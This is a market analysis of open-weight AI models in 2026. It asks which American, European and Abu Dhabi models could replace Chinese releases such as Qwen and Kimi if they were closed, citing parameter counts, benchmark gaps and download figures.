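Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can download, already fills most of the gap left by Qwen4-Max. The gap would grow only if Moonshot and the other Chinese developers also closed their models, and American companies would then be the most obvious replacements.

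American developers have been catching up from a long way behind. In five of the first seven months of 2026, their largest original open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest from a Chinese developer had at least 754 billion in all seven. 腾讯科技 lists two American exceptions, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 561 billion parameters and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling with 952 billion.

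A company that lost access to new Chinese models could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka estimates is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia is also a promising alternative because it profits from selling chips and can give models away to increase demand for its hardware.

There are also options outside both countries. The French company Mistral released a well-received model in the autumn. In September, IFM, a research institute at a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2-Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. It scored about 11 points below GLM-5.3 on the version of the Intelligence Index that Interconnects lists, so it is a weak substitute for a flagship model but usable for less demanding work.

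Western developers are closest to offering a replacement for the small Qwen models. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini gained 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, a record pace for a Western model. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 in its first month. According to 凤凰网科技, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Apache-licensed Muse-Glimmer-30B has 1.25 million.

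Models this popular are hard to replace. Developers have spent years building tools around Qwen and adapting its models to particular languages and tasks. A company that switched from a fine-tuned Qwen model to Inkling or Muse-Glimmer would have to repeat the training and testing, and might get worse results at first. It has little reason to switch while Alibaba keeps releasing small models under a permissive licence.
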